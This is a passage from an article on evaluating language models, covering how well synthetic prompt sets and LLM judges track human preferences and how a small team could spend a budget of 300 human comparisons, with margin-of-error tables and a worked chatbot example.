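| Honesty, ArmoRM | 55.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Honesty, DPA | 56.7% | 67.9% | 74.6% |

The learned weights were clearly better than equal weights in every row, and better than the best single task in three of the four. The preferences were scores that the reward models in the first column gave to each model's answers to IFEval's prompts. No person ranked the models, so the experiment shows that weights can reproduce a reward model's ranking, but not whether they would reproduce a human one.

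The method also needs far more data than most teams have. It needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Twenty models were enough in one experiment, but only because the researchers already knew the results when they chose them.

Ten models form only 45 pairs, so a set of 500 prompts with one adjustable weight each has far more weights than pairs to match. Some set of weights will almost always reproduce the human order perfectly, even if that order is random, but those weights will be of little use for predicting how people would rank an eleventh model. A small team would do better to set a few weights in advance, such as weighting each subject by its share of customers' questions.

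### How to spend 300 human comparisons

A team with a synthetic prompt set and several candidate models might have money for 300 human comparisons. HUMAINE's participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes per comparison, so 300 comparisons would cost about £675 in pay. Comparing single answers takes less time than comparing whole conversations, so it would cost less.

**Models.** The team can first run its prompt set on models that already have a suitable public human ranking. This costs no human votes, and it shows whether the set can at least separate strong models from weak ones. The 300 comparisons should go to the candidates that the team might really choose and that the set places close together. Every extra model makes the answer less precise:

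| Models | Pairs | Comparisons per pair | Margin of error on each win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 6 points |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 10 points |
| 4 | 6 | 50 | 14 points |
| 10 | 45 | 6 or 7 | 38 points |

Combining the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model narrows these margins somewhat, but ten models are still far too many. Two or three are realistic.

With three candidates, the team can begin with 40 comparisons for each pair and use the rest on the pair that matters most for its decision. Showdown uses a more general rule that favours pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. For two evenly matched models, the 21st vote reduces it about ten times as much as the 101st. That rule suits building a whole leaderboard, but a team making one choice has no reason to measure every pair equally well. The team should fix the total number of votes beforehand, because stopping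 as soon as one model is ahead makes it more likely to mistake a chance lead for a real difference.

The comparisons should use real questions. If the product has no users yet, the team can ask likely customers what they recently needed to know, as Kucia and Gawlik did with students. Collecting one vote on each of 300 questions is better than collecting three votes on each of 100. If differences between questions account for 30% of the variation in votes, the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points with 300 questions and 7.2 with 100.

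The questions people vote on should be a random sample, or follow the mix of subjects that the team expects. If people vote only on questions where two judges disagree, the results won't apply to the other questions without further correction, because the disputed ones are unusual.

Each voter should see the two answers in random order, without the models' names, and say which is better overall. The answers should have the formatting and length that customers would see, since both affect which answer people prefer. The voters should resemble the customers in language and age, and all the votes should come from the same few weeks.

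The company in the opening example could use this plan for its customer chatbot. Its judge picked model A over model B on 58% of 500 generated prompts. The company would pay 300 likely customers to bring one question each and vote on the two models' answers, and it would run the judge on the same answers.

| Test | Share won by A |
|---|---|
| Judge, 500 generated prompts | 58% |
| Judge, 300 customer questions | 53% |
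| Customers, the same 300 questions | 47% |

The customers' result has a margin of error of about 6 points, so A's true share is probably between 41% and 53%. That range excludes the 58% that the synthetic test suggested, but it doesn't prove that B is better.

The other two rows help locate the error. Changing the prompts lowered A's share by 5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 and could be chance. Replacing the judge with customers lowered it by another 6 points. Both judged the same answers, and if they disagreed on a quarter of them, the margin of error is just under 6 points. The evidence against the judge is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence against the prompts. The company can choose between A and B on price or speed, and it should test another judge against the same 300 votes before writing new prompts.
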